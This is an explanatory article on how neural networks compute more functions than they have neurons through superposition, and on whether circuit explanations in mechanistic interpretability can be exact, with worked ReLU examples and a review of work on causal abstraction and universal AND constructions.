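# Computation in superposition and whether exact circuit explanations are possible

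## Features, interference and circuits

Computation in superposition lets a neural network compute more functions of its input than it has neurons. The functions share neurons, which introduces errors, but these stay small as long as only a few of the properties that the network represents are present at once. The idea belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that tries to infer a trained network's algorithm from its weights. Researchers in this field usually present the algorithm as a circuit, a diagram in which a few meaningful quantities combine to produce another. When one neuron serves many functions, it is not obvious whether such a diagram shows the network's mechanism or a simplified version of it.

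The theory mostly uses one building block, the ReLU layer. Each of the layer's d neurons multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. This last step is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), and it is the only nonlinear step in the layer. The d outputs are the layer's activations, and together they form a vector, an arrow in d-dimensional space.

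A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the text mentions Texas". In the simplest models a feature is either on (1) or off (0); in others it can take a range of values. What makes a property a feature is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several working definitions and wrote with this one in mind: a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They acknowledged that this definition is slightly circular, and it also refers to a larger network than the one under study. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) define features without reference to a larger network, as units of representation that do not break down into simpler independent factors.

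When a feature is on, it adds a fixed vector, its feature direction, to the layer's activations. With m features whose values are f₁, f₂, … and whose directions are v₁, v₂, …, the activations are

a = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ.

A feature may be a complicated function of the text; only the step from feature values to activations is linear. The formula is a hypothesis about real networks. It fits many findings, but the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) also lists quantities that language models represent along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

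A later layer gets a feature's value back with a readout, a fixed weighted sum of the activations. The simplest choice of weights is the feature's own direction. If all directions have length 1, the readout of feature 1 is

v₁·a = f₁ + (v₁·v₂)f₂ + (v₁·v₃)f₃ + …

The first term is the desired value. The other terms are interference, the contribution of other active features. Each dot product, such as v₁·v₂, is the cosine of the angle between two directions, so it is zero when they are perpendicular. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If the network represents more than d features, some directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

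### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5, so each active feature lowers the readouts of the other two by half its value. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement as a worked example, and Elhage and colleagues found it in small trained networks.

| Features that are on | Readouts of features 1, 2, 3 | The same after a ReLU |
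|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With only feature 2 on, the readout of feature 1 is −0.5 where it should be 0. A ReLU clips it to 0, and all three values come out exactly right. With features 1 and 2 both on, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, though a cut-off anywhere between 0 and 0.5 still picks out the right two features. With all three on, the directions cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty input, so no readout can tell the two inputs apart.

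The arrangement therefore works only under sparsity, the condition that few features are active on any one input. Suppose each of the three features is on one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Plain readouts are then wrong whenever any feature is on, which happens on about 3 per cent of inputs. With the ReLU, errors occur only when two features are on together, which happens on about 0.03 per cent of inputs. The ReLU thus makes errors about a hundred times rarer, and the reduction is larger when features are rarer.

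Papers state the sparsity condition in one of two ways. Elhage and colleagues give each feature a probability of being zero. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) instead allows at most k of the m features to be on for any input. This hard limit is more convenient for proofs. If no two directions overlap by more than a small amount μ, the interference in any readout is at most kμ, whichever features are on. The number of directions a layer can hold while keeping μ small grows exponentially with its width, so overlaps in wide layers can be much smaller than the one half in the plane example.

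Ordinary training produces such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Neighbouring features in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart and interfere positively, by about 0.31, which a ReLU alone does not remove. A negative bias does, but it also lowers the output for an active feature by 0.31. A version of the network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

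### Circuits, and the AND in a reasoning step

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced the circuit as an object of study in *Zoom In* (2020). They defined it as a subgraph consisting of a set of features and the weighted edges between them in the original network. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, they traced how a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows, and they reported circuits that implement simple logic (AND, OR and XOR) on visual features. Many of their features were single neurons, so an edge was a weight, or a small patch of weights, that one could look up.

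The method has difficulty with polysemantic neurons, which activate on several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, activates on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, their one connection represents 25 connections between meanings, which can't be considered separately. They hoped it might be possible to "unfold" such a network into one with pure features. Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but Shi and colleagues give two other causes. If feature directions are perpendicular to each other but not aligned with the neurons, every neuron looks mixed even though the features don't overlap. And in small networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately, random initial weights can still put several features on one neuron, and they remain there after training.

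A circuit for a reasoning step almost has to include logic. Take a prompt that asks for the capital of Texas. Let a be 1 if the text asks for a capital and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it mentions Texas and 0 otherwise. The conclusion "Austin" should follow only when both are 1, since texts mention Texas for many reasons and most capitals are not Austin. This conclusion is a AND b, which a weighted sum cannot compute, even with an added constant. The constant must be 0 for the result to be 0 when neither fact holds. Both weights must then be 0 for the result to be 0 when only one fact holds, so the result is also 0 when both hold.

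One ReLU neuron is enough to fix this:

ReLU(a + b − 1) = a AND b.

With neither fact the sum is −1, with one it is 0, and the ReLU outputs 0 in both cases. With both facts the sum is 1, and the ReLU outputs 1. This neuron computes only this AND, and its two incoming weights can be read directly as a circuit diagram. Hänni and colleagues use this design as the naive baseline. A network that computes the AND of every pair of m features this way needs m(m − 1)/2 neurons, which is 499,500 for a thousand features.

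### Storing and computing

The three-direction example computes nothing new. At best, it returns the three values it was given. Hänni and colleagues call this representational superposition and distinguish it from computation in superposition, where a layer computes more new nonlinear functions of the features than it has neurons. Elhage and colleagues had already trained a small network to compute absolute values this way. Features can be stored well enough to show which are on, but not well enough to compute an AND of them. When features 1 and 2 are both on in the example, their clipped readouts give the AND neuron an input of 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, so it fails to detect that both are on.

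A better-chosen neuron gets around the problem. Let it take the readouts of features 1 and 2 before any clipping, with a weight of 2 on each and a bias of −1. Written out in terms of the features themselves, its output is

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃ − 1).

This equals the AND of features 1 and 2 on every input with at most two features on. When all three are on, it outputs 0 instead of 1. By symmetry, three neurons of this kind compute all three pairwise ANDs from only two-dimensional activations. This is computation on features in superposition, but it does not yet save any neurons, because it uses three neurons to compute three functions.

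The term −2f₃ means that feature 3 inhibits the neuron more strongly than either feature 1 or feature 2 excites it. Nobody drawing a circuit for "feature 1 and feature 2, so the conclusion" would include an edge from feature 3. The edge exists only because the three features' directions share a plane. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights and regard them as a central issue in going from explaining a network's behaviour on one example to describing its circuits in general.

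### The imagined larger network

Elhage and colleagues hypothesized from their small networks that the networks people train in practice are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In this hypothesis, each feature has its own neuron in the larger network, so features don't interfere with each other. The trained network compresses the same features into fewer dimensions, which creates noise where they overlap. Bereska and Gavves describe the same idea in their review and present polysemantic neurons as the visible effect of this compression.

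This was thin evidence about large models. Elhage and colleagues used tiny networks and synthetic data, and they called it very unclear what would carry over to real networks. They pointed out that real networks show much of what the small ones do, such as having monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in the same layer. But polysemantic neurons have other possible causes, so the match is suggestive at most. The phrase "in some sense" also leaves open how close the noisy copy has to be to count as a simulation.

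If the hypothesis is roughly right, circuits are most naturally described in the larger network. There the AND neuron has weights of 1, 1 and 0 from the three features, and the diagram with two edges is correct. In the trained network the weights are 1, 1 and −2. The two neurons agree on every input with at most two features on, which covers all but one input in a million if each feature is on one time in a hundred. But they don't have the same connections. This leaves open whether the diagram describes the trained network, accurately except in a rare case, or describes a different network that the trained one resembles.

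## What it would mean for a circuit explanation to be exact

The diagram with two edges correctly predicts the trained neuron's output whenever at most two features are on, but it leaves out the connection from feature 3. Whether it counts as exact depends on what "exact" means, and four meanings matter for circuits:

1. *Exact after thresholding.* Rounding the network's outputs to 0 or 1 gives the outputs of the diagram. An output of 0.8 counts as 1.
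2. *Exact within a tolerance.* The unrounded outputs differ from those of the diagram by at most a small amount ε. With ε = 0.1, an output of 0.8 no longer counts as 1.
3. *Exact under intervention.* The intermediate values in the diagram correspond to something inside the network, and changing one of them has the same effect in both.
4. *Complete in its weights.* Every weight that affects the output has a place in the diagram. If the diagram leaves a weight out, setting that weight to zero must leave every unrounded output unchanged.

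Any tolerance below one half guarantees exactness after thresholding, but neither of these output tests checks how the network reaches its answer.

### Testing the intermediate steps

Take a circuit with two gates. Let a be 1 if the text asks for a capital, b be 1 if it mentions Texas, and c be 1 if it breaks off where the answer belongs. The first gate computes t = a AND b (the answer is Austin). The second computes y = t AND c (the next word is "Austin"). Two small networks produce y without error on all eight inputs:

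Network A: h = ReLU(a + b − 1), y = ReLU(h + c − 1)

Network B: h = ReLU(b + c − 1), y = ReLU(h + a − 1)

The circuit describes network A. Network B combines the same three facts in a different order and never computes t. A researcher can't tell the two apart by comparing their outputs, but can with an interchange intervention. The researcher runs a network on a source input and records an internal value, then runs the same network on a base input with the recorded value in place of the original one.

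Suppose the base text asks for a capital, does not mention Texas, and stops where the answer belongs (a = 1, b = 0, c = 1). The source text asks for the capital of Texas but continues with something else (a = 1, b = 1, c = 0). In the circuit, t is 1 on the source. Putting this value into the base, where c is 1, should change y from 0 to 1. In network A, h is 1 on the source, and the swap gives y = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. In network B, h is 0 on the source because c is 0 there, so y stays at 0 after the swap.

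The usual score for such tests is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the circuit give the same output. Eight bases and eight sources allow 64 swaps. Network A agrees with the circuit on all 64, and network B on 52, or 81 per cent. A network that never computes the intermediate value can score high because most swaps should leave the output unchanged, and on those the network and the circuit usually agree by default. Of the 12 swaps that should change the output, network B gets 6 right.

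The general notion behind this test is causal abstraction. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat both the network and the circuit as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that fixes each variable's value from the others. An alignment gives every circuit variable its own group of neurons, along with a rule that translates the group's activations into the variable's value. No neuron belongs to two groups, and some may belong to none. Together, the translation rules form a map τ from states of the network to states of the circuit. They also determine a map ω, which takes an intervention i on the network to the corresponding intervention on the circuit, if there is one. The circuit is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every such i,

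τ(network's state under i) = circuit's state under ω(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the circuit.

In practice, circuit explanations are weakest on neurons that are not assigned to a group. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, point out that full causal abstraction requires accounting for all the network's states, including giving a causal reason for leaving any component out. Interchange intervention accuracy does not enforce this, since the swaps only change neurons that the alignment uses. A circuit can therefore pass every swap and still be missing some weights.

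Superposition causes another difficulty, because features that share neurons can't have separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues deal with shared neurons by changing coordinates first. In one of their examples, two on/off inputs pass through a 20-degree rotation, so that neither of two neurons holds either input. Rotating back recovers both inputs, and an ordinary AND follows. This works for perpendicular directions. But a layer with d neurons has only d coordinates, however one chooses them, so at most d features can have a coordinate of their own. In the plane with three features, the directions sum to zero, which gives

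a = (f₁ − f₃)v₁ + (f₂ − f₃)v₂,

where a is again the vector of activations. Swapping the coordinate for feature 1 from one input to another also carries over some of feature 3. With features in superposition, an intervention on one feature is itself only approximately clean.

### All inputs, nearly all, or the average

Each criterion also needs a stated range of inputs. The match may have to hold on every input (or every input with at most k active features, as in many proofs), on all but a negligible fraction of inputs, or only on average.

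Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, give definitions that fit these choices. They measure the distance between the two sides of the equation for causal abstraction. Their strictest definition requires this distance to be at most α for every input and every intervention, so α = 0 is exact abstraction. If the inputs have probabilities, one can instead bound the expected distance, or the probability that the distance exceeds a threshold β for serious errors. They write out this last definition for models that share the same variables, and note that it extends to abstraction in the same way.

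These probabilistic versions still measure a model by its worst intervention. Beckers and colleagues consider that too strict for many purposes, since the point of an abstraction is often to ignore rare low-level cases. Someone who sets a room to 70°F, for example, does not consider reaching that average by superheating one corner and freezing the rest. Beckers and colleagues therefore also allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out an intervention. For a neural network, that distribution could give little weight to activations that no real text would produce. Approximate abstraction is also the realistic aim for large models, according to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024).

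An average error can be misleading, because an average of 0.01 can come from an error of 0.01 on every input or an error of 1 on one input in a hundred. Thresholding removes only the small errors.

A "negligible fraction" of errors can also be misleading when features are rare. Suppose again that each feature is on one time in a hundred. The neuron with weights 1, 1 and −2 then gets its AND wrong on one input in a million. But its AND is true on only one input in ten thousand, so it misses one in a hundred of the cases it should detect. A diagram that always outputs 0 would be right on 99.99 per cent of inputs. The error rate has to be small among the inputs where the conclusion holds as well as among all inputs.

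### Exact, short and discrete

Exactness alone is easy to achieve. A list of the network's weights, together with the rule for the ReLU, satisfies all four criteria on every input. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already know every low-level causal fact about a deep learning model, but that these facts do not help people understand it. Even one layer of 1,000 neurons that reads 1,000 activations has a million weights. People want a circuit explanation that is exact, short enough to follow, and made of discrete steps such as "both facts hold, so the conclusion holds".

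These demands can conflict even in a tiny network. Geiger and colleagues describe one that computes the larger of two positive numbers x₁ and x₂ as

½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ + x₂].

They condense it into a discrete step that checks which number is larger and outputs that one. They present this step as an abstraction of the network, and its output is correct for every pair, but it fails under an interchange intervention. Let the base be (3, 1) and the source (1, 9). The second number is larger in the source, so after the swap the discrete step outputs the second number of the base, which is 1. The network stores how much larger the second number is, which is 8, so the swap gives ½(0 + 8 + 3 + 1) = 6. The discrete step describes the network's outputs exactly, but it replaces a magnitude inside the network with a yes or no.

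### Maps that match almost anything

Even a perfect score under intervention may say little about the network. Researchers usually look for circuit variables along rotated axes of a layer's activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any one-to-one map, however complicated. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps, a network matches every algorithm that solves its task. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

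- The possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values from actual inputs or from earlier interventions of this kind. Roughly, a complicated map can use the activations as a label that identifies the input, look up what the algorithm would do with that input, and choose activations that lead to the right output. The map then contains most of the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

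The assumption about information excludes Network B. When c = 0, its value h is 0 whether or not the text mentions Texas, so no map, however complicated, can recover t from the hidden layer. The mismatch with the circuit is therefore real. Large networks may not rule out such a map. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers, the architecture of current language models, almost surely lose no information at random initialization if rounding is ignored.

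The last assumption limits the theorem to networks that can do the task. The paper's broader claim, that almost any network matches almost any algorithm, depends on its experiments. In the more realistic of these, language models from the Pythia family had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm first determines the order in which the two names recur, then picks the recipient's name. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. But with a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues also aligned the algorithm with the 31- and 70-million-parameter models, and they reached perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. In a separate experiment on a small network that compares pairs of vectors, the most complex maps reached over 80 per cent accuracy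 before the network was trained.

Two findings qualify this. First, when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, so the match depended partly on memorization. Second, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own, while the non-linear map's did not. On the 410-million-parameter model, which only began to learn the task around step 3,000, an eight-layer non-linear map scored close to perfectly throughout training. The linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to read this as support for linear representations but cannot justify that reading formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.

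If networks only use features along linear directions, researchers can restrict the maps to linear ones, and most of the problem goes away. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports non-linear representations in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols, but no known example of a causal variable realized non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Networks could encode some concepts non-linearly and still use only linear features, because a concept can be present in the activations in a form that the network does not use. Circuits built from feature directions and fixed readouts already assume linearity, so the theorem does not apply to them directly, but their exactness depends on whether that assumption is right for the network in question.

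Similar caution applies to sparse autoencoders, which estimate a network's features from its activations. In a 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points score nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. For claims near the top, they call for an intervention with a measured change in behaviour. Given the results on untrained Pythia models, the intervention should also be repeated on a random network as a control.

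### Many circuits in one small network

False matches can also arise without a flexible map. Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Their first example uses two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

They searched from the network to the algorithm and from the algorithm to the network. In the first search, they tried every subnetwork and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to read each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because the search ignored gates spread over several neurons. In the second search, they took two formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their gates under interchange interventions.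 They found 159 alignments with perfect accuracy, including some for each formula. Most of the resulting explanations are incompatible because they attribute different gates to the network or put the same gate in different places.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they searched from the network, and from 8 to 3,700 when they searched from the algorithm. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, they could search only the last few layers, which contained 3,209 valid circuits.

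In an experiment relevant to superposition, Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once. The number of explanations per gate fell as they went from one gate to four, then stopped changing significantly. They had expected that training on more gates would leave less of the network unused. If the same holds elsewhere, some of the ambiguity comes from the spare capacity of networks trained on a single trivial task, and explanations of large language models may be less ambiguous. This remains uncertain because the networks tested had at most five neurons per hidden layer.

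The 85 subnetworks are exact after thresholding and the 159 alignments are exact under intervention, but neither test requires an explanation to account for all the weights. Adding that requirement would rule out subnetworks that omit active parts of the network, although different interpretations of the same neurons could still meet it. In these experiments, neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation.

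Méloux and colleagues discuss whether a unique explanation is necessary. For predicting or controlling a model, several explanations may serve equally well, just as physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics. That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants to steer a model, but it does not help someone who claims that a particular circuit is how the network produces its output, because that claim implies that the incompatible alternatives are wrong.

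### Two AND neurons

The dedicated neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) satisfies all four criteria. It outputs exactly 0 or 1 on each of its four inputs, so its output needs no rounding. Replacing its value with its value on another input has the same effect as doing the same to the gate. The diagram includes both of its weights and its bias.

Now let one neuron serve two ANDs, one of features 1 and 2 and the other of features 1 and 3:

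n = ReLU(2f₁ + f₂ + f₃ − 2).

On its own, n can't tell which of the two ANDs is true, since it equals 1 in both cases. But many networks, including transformers, also pass a layer's inputs along to later layers. The readouts can then use features 2 and 3 directly:

r₁₂ = n + ½f₂ − ½f₃ − ½

r₁₃ = n − ½f₂ + ½f₃ − ½

| Features that are on | n | r₁₂ | r₁₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| none, or only 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
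| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With a cut-off at 0.5, both readouts are correct on every input, so the diagram "feature 1 and feature 2, so the conclusion" is exact after thresholding, without any sparsity condition. The values before thresholding are much less accurate. When only feature 3 is on, r₁₂ is −1 instead of 0, which is outside any tolerance below 1.

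Whether the diagram is exact under intervention depends on which part of the network is taken to represent the AND. Swaps succeed trivially if it is the thresholded readout, because the readout is already the answer, but they fail if it is the shared neuron n. For example, if only feature 2 is on and we replace n with 1, its value when features 1 and 3 are on, the readout r₁₂ rises from 0 to 1. This indicates that features 1 and 2 are both on, although neither input had both.

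The diagram also leaves out two weights, feature 3's weight of 1 into the neuron and its weight of −½ into the readout r₁₂. Both change the unrounded value of r₁₂, so omitting them makes the diagram an idealization that misdescribes the network, not just a less detailed description of it.

The shared neuron has a short, exact explanation. When features are either on or off, n equals f₁(f₂ + f₃), the number of features 2 and 3 that are on together with feature 1. Together with the two readout formulas, this accounts for every weight and holds under any swap of n. But it describes both ANDs jointly, and neither has its own mechanism inside the neuron. Parameter decomposition, a family of methods that splits a network's weights into components, tries to recover separate mechanisms in such cases. The joint explanation fits on one line for two ANDs, but for a neuron that helps compute thousands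 of functions, it may be no shorter than the list of weights.

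## Computing every pairwise AND with few neurons

The neuron n in the last example was used for two ANDs, and each readout needed extra terms to separate them. Hänni and colleagues found a design in which one neuron can be used for thousands of ANDs. Their task, which they call universal AND, starts with m on/off features, at most k of which are on at once. A single ReLU layer must make the AND of every pair available to a fixed readout. Using one neuron per pair would give no errors. The shared design has a small error in each readout but needs far fewer neurons when m is large.

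### Random connections and averages

Suppose first that the input features are not in superposition, so each has a coordinate of its own. The construction has three parts:

1. Each neuron reads a random selection of the features. For every neuron and every feature, the weight is 1 with a small probability p and 0 otherwise.
2. Every neuron has a bias of −1.
3. The readout for a pair of features is the average output of all the neurons that read both.

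If c of the features that a neuron reads are on, its output is ReLU(c − 1), which is 0 when c is 0 or 1, 1 when c is 2, and 2 when c is 3. The output therefore shows whether at least two of the features are on, but not which ones. The average for A and B shows whether those two are on because every neuron in it reads both, while any other feature usually reaches only a few of those neurons.

Suppose five neurons read both A and B. Neuron 1 also reads C, neurons 2 and 3 also read D, and neurons 4 and 5 also read E.

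| Features that are on | Outputs of neurons 1 to 5 | Readout of A AND B | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| C and D | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| A, C and D | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A, C, D and E | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

With A and C on, neuron 1 responds as if A and B were on, and the readout rises to 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 removes this error. With A, C and D on, three of the five neurons respond this way, so the readout is 0.6 and the threshold gives the wrong answer.

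Every error in the table is an overestimate. When A and B are both on, every neuron in the average outputs at least 1, so the readout never misses a true AND and its only errors are false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 0.9 would therefore correct the answer for A, C and D without missing any true ANDs. No cut-off would fix the last row, because the five neurons have exactly the same outputs there as when A and B are on. When features are rare, even infrequent false alarms can outnumber the correct detections.

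### How sparsity limits the interference

In a layer of d neurons, a given pair shares about dp² of them, and a fraction of about p of those also reads any given third feature. The average interference then depends on how many members of the pair are on:

- If both are on, each other active feature adds about p to the readout, so the error is at most about (k − 2)p.
- If one is on, each other active feature can stand in for the missing one, and the error is at most about (k − 1)p.
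- If neither is on, a shared neuron responds only if it reads two other active features. The error is at most about k(k − 1)p²/2, which is much smaller.

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, the research post that preceded the paper, derives these errors by counting the neurons that three or four given features share. The total error depends on the sparsity k. If many features are on at once, the errors add up to more than one half, whatever the cut-off.

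A small p keeps the interference low, but if p is too small, some pairs share no neurons. If pairs share five neurons on average, about 0.7 per cent of them share none, and the layer can't compute their ANDs. Small shared groups also make the fractions uneven. In the table, D reaches two of the five neurons and C only one. More neurons solve both problems, because p can then be small while dp² is large.

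With m = 1,000 features, at most three of them on, d = 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each neuron reads about 100 features and so helps compute about 5,000 ANDs. About 100 neurons read both features in any given pair. When three features are on, the readout for a pair averages 1.1 if both of its features are on, 0.2 if one is, and 0.03 if neither is. Using one neuron per pair would require 499,500 neurons, about fifty times as many.

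These are averages, and some features will by chance be overrepresented in some shared groups. By a rough binomial estimate, when only one member of a pair is on, the pair's readout would reach 0.5 a few times in a billion. An input with three features on has 2,991 such readouts, so fewer than one input in ten thousand would produce any false alarm. That may be good enough in practice, but it doesn't guarantee correct readouts for every input.

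The saving is also limited to neurons. The 10,000 neurons have about a million incoming connections, as many as the design with one neuron per pair, but they need far more outgoing connections because each readout averages about 100 neurons instead of using one. The post does not claim that any practical network has a layer that reads out every pair. Later layers would read only the ANDs they need.

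### Three features at a time

The same neurons can also provide ANDs of three features. Write r(AB) for the average over the neurons that read A and B, and r(ABC) for the average over those that read all three. Then

A AND B AND C ≈ r(AB) + r(AC) + r(BC) − r(ABC).

When all three features are on and the averages don't interfere, the first three terms are 1 each and the last is 2, so the result is 3 − 2 = 1. When only A and B are on, r(AB) and r(ABC) are both 1 and cancel, so the result is 0. In the layer with 10,000 neurons, about ten neurons read any given three features. With no other features active, the readout averages 1.3 when all three are on and 0.2 when only two are, so the errors are larger than for pairs.

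Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of ANDs of different sizes. For example, the exclusive or of a and b is a + b − 2(a AND b). But the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of features in the function, so in practice a single layer is limited to functions of a few features.

This affects the two-step circuit for "Austin", which starts from three facts: the text asks for a capital, it mentions Texas, and it breaks off where the answer belongs. A single layer of this kind can compute the conclusion directly from these facts. The intermediate value "the answer is Austin" can be read from the layer, and so can the AND of the second and third facts, which nobody would draw as a step. Neither comes before the other, because the readout adds all the pairwise averages at once.

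### What the theorem guarantees

Hänni and colleagues proved that this approach works on every permitted input if the layer is wide enough. Fix the maximum number k of active features and a tolerance ε. For all sufficiently large m, there is a one-layer ReLU network whose readouts for all pairs are within ε of the correct values on every input with at most k features on. Its width is

d = polylog(m)/ε²,

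where polylog(m) stands for some fixed power of the logarithm of m.

The proof uses randomness to show that a suitable fixed network exists. For any one input, the probability that random weights produce too large an error falls faster than any power of 1/m. The number of inputs with at most k features on grows only as a power of m. For large m, the probabilities for all these inputs therefore add up to less than 1, so at least one choice of weights works for all of them. The proof doesn't show that training would find such weights. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found that a network trained on the task learns dense weights instead.

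Going from a million features to a trillion multiplies the number of pairs by a trillion but only doubles the logarithm of the number of features. The eighth power of that logarithm, which is the factor Shi and colleagues give for this theorem, grows 256-fold.

However, that factor is already enormous at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, the eighth power of the base-2 logarithm is about 25 billion. That is a twentieth of the 500 billion neurons needed to give each pair its own, but a tolerance of 0.1 multiplies the required width by 100, making it larger than one neuron per pair. These figures aren't actual requirements, because the theorem leaves a constant factor open. Switching from base-2 to natural logarithms, for example, makes the result about 19 times smaller.

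For 1,000 features, the same formula gives almost 100 million neurons. This is far too pessimistic when only three features are on, since the direct calculation above found that 10,000 neurons are nearly always enough. With more features on, the construction does run into difficulty. *Computation in Superposition*, an unsigned set of notes on the construction, takes rough sizes from Anthropic's study of a small language model: about 4,000 features, 500 neurons, and 10 to 20 features on at once. At those sizes, p must be well below 0.05 to 0.1 to keep interference low, but above about 0.18 for all pairs to share a neuron. At p = 0.03, only about 36 per cent of pairs share one.

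Even that figure is too optimistic. Most of those pairs share exactly one neuron, so the readout can't average over several. If one member of such a pair is on together with nine features outside the pair, the neuron reads at least one of the nine about a quarter of the time, and the readout is then at least 1 when it should be 0. A network of this size could still compute a chosen subset of ANDs, but not all of them by this method. According to the post, real models, if they do something similar, probably differ from the construction in important ways to keep errors low at finite sizes.

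### When the inputs are already in superposition

A layer inside a real network usually receives features in superposition, so a neuron can't read a feature from its own coordinate. The construction instead sets a neuron's weights to the sum of the directions of the features it reads, which makes its input the sum of their readouts. Features that are off now add interference to this sum instead of exactly 0.

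Suppose that the incoming layer also has width d and that the directions are random. An active feature then changes the readout of another feature by about 1/√d, upwards or downwards. Leaving out logarithmic factors, p is about 1/√d, so each neuron reads about m/√d features. Their random errors partly cancel, and the total grows with the square root of their number:

total noise ≈ √(m/√d) × 1/√d = √(m/d^1.5).

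Once the noise approaches 1, it is as large as the effect of a real active feature, and neurons respond at random. The layer can therefore handle m features only if m < d^1.5, or equivalently d > m^(2/3). With d = 10,000, the limit is about a million features. At that limit, each neuron reads about 10,000 features, each with an error of about 0.01, and the total noise is about 1. With 100,000 features, the noise falls to about 0.3.

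The paper's abstract gives a width of m^(2/3) for universal AND with inputs in superposition. The single-layer theorem gives a smaller width, about √m/ε² up to logarithmic factors, for fixed k and a suitable choice of feature directions. Both statements can be true, since m^(2/3) is larger than √m. In the body, the exponent 2/3 appears in the theorem about multi-layer circuits, where error correction between layers has to satisfy the same noise condition. For a million features, ignoring the other factors, √m is 1,000 neurons and m^(2/3) is 10,000.

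### Untrained layers

Neither exponent is a lower limit for a single layer. Hänni and colleagues proved that a layer with random weights, which nobody designed or trained, already makes every pairwise AND readable. Four neurons without biases are enough to see why:

| Weights on A and B | Weight in the readout | Output, only A on | Output, only B on | Output, both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ½ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
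| 1 and −1 | −½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 1 | −½ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 and −1 | ½ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron's readout weight is positive if its weights on A and B have the same sign and negative if the signs differ. The weighted sum of the outputs is 0 when only A or only B is on, and 1 when both are on.

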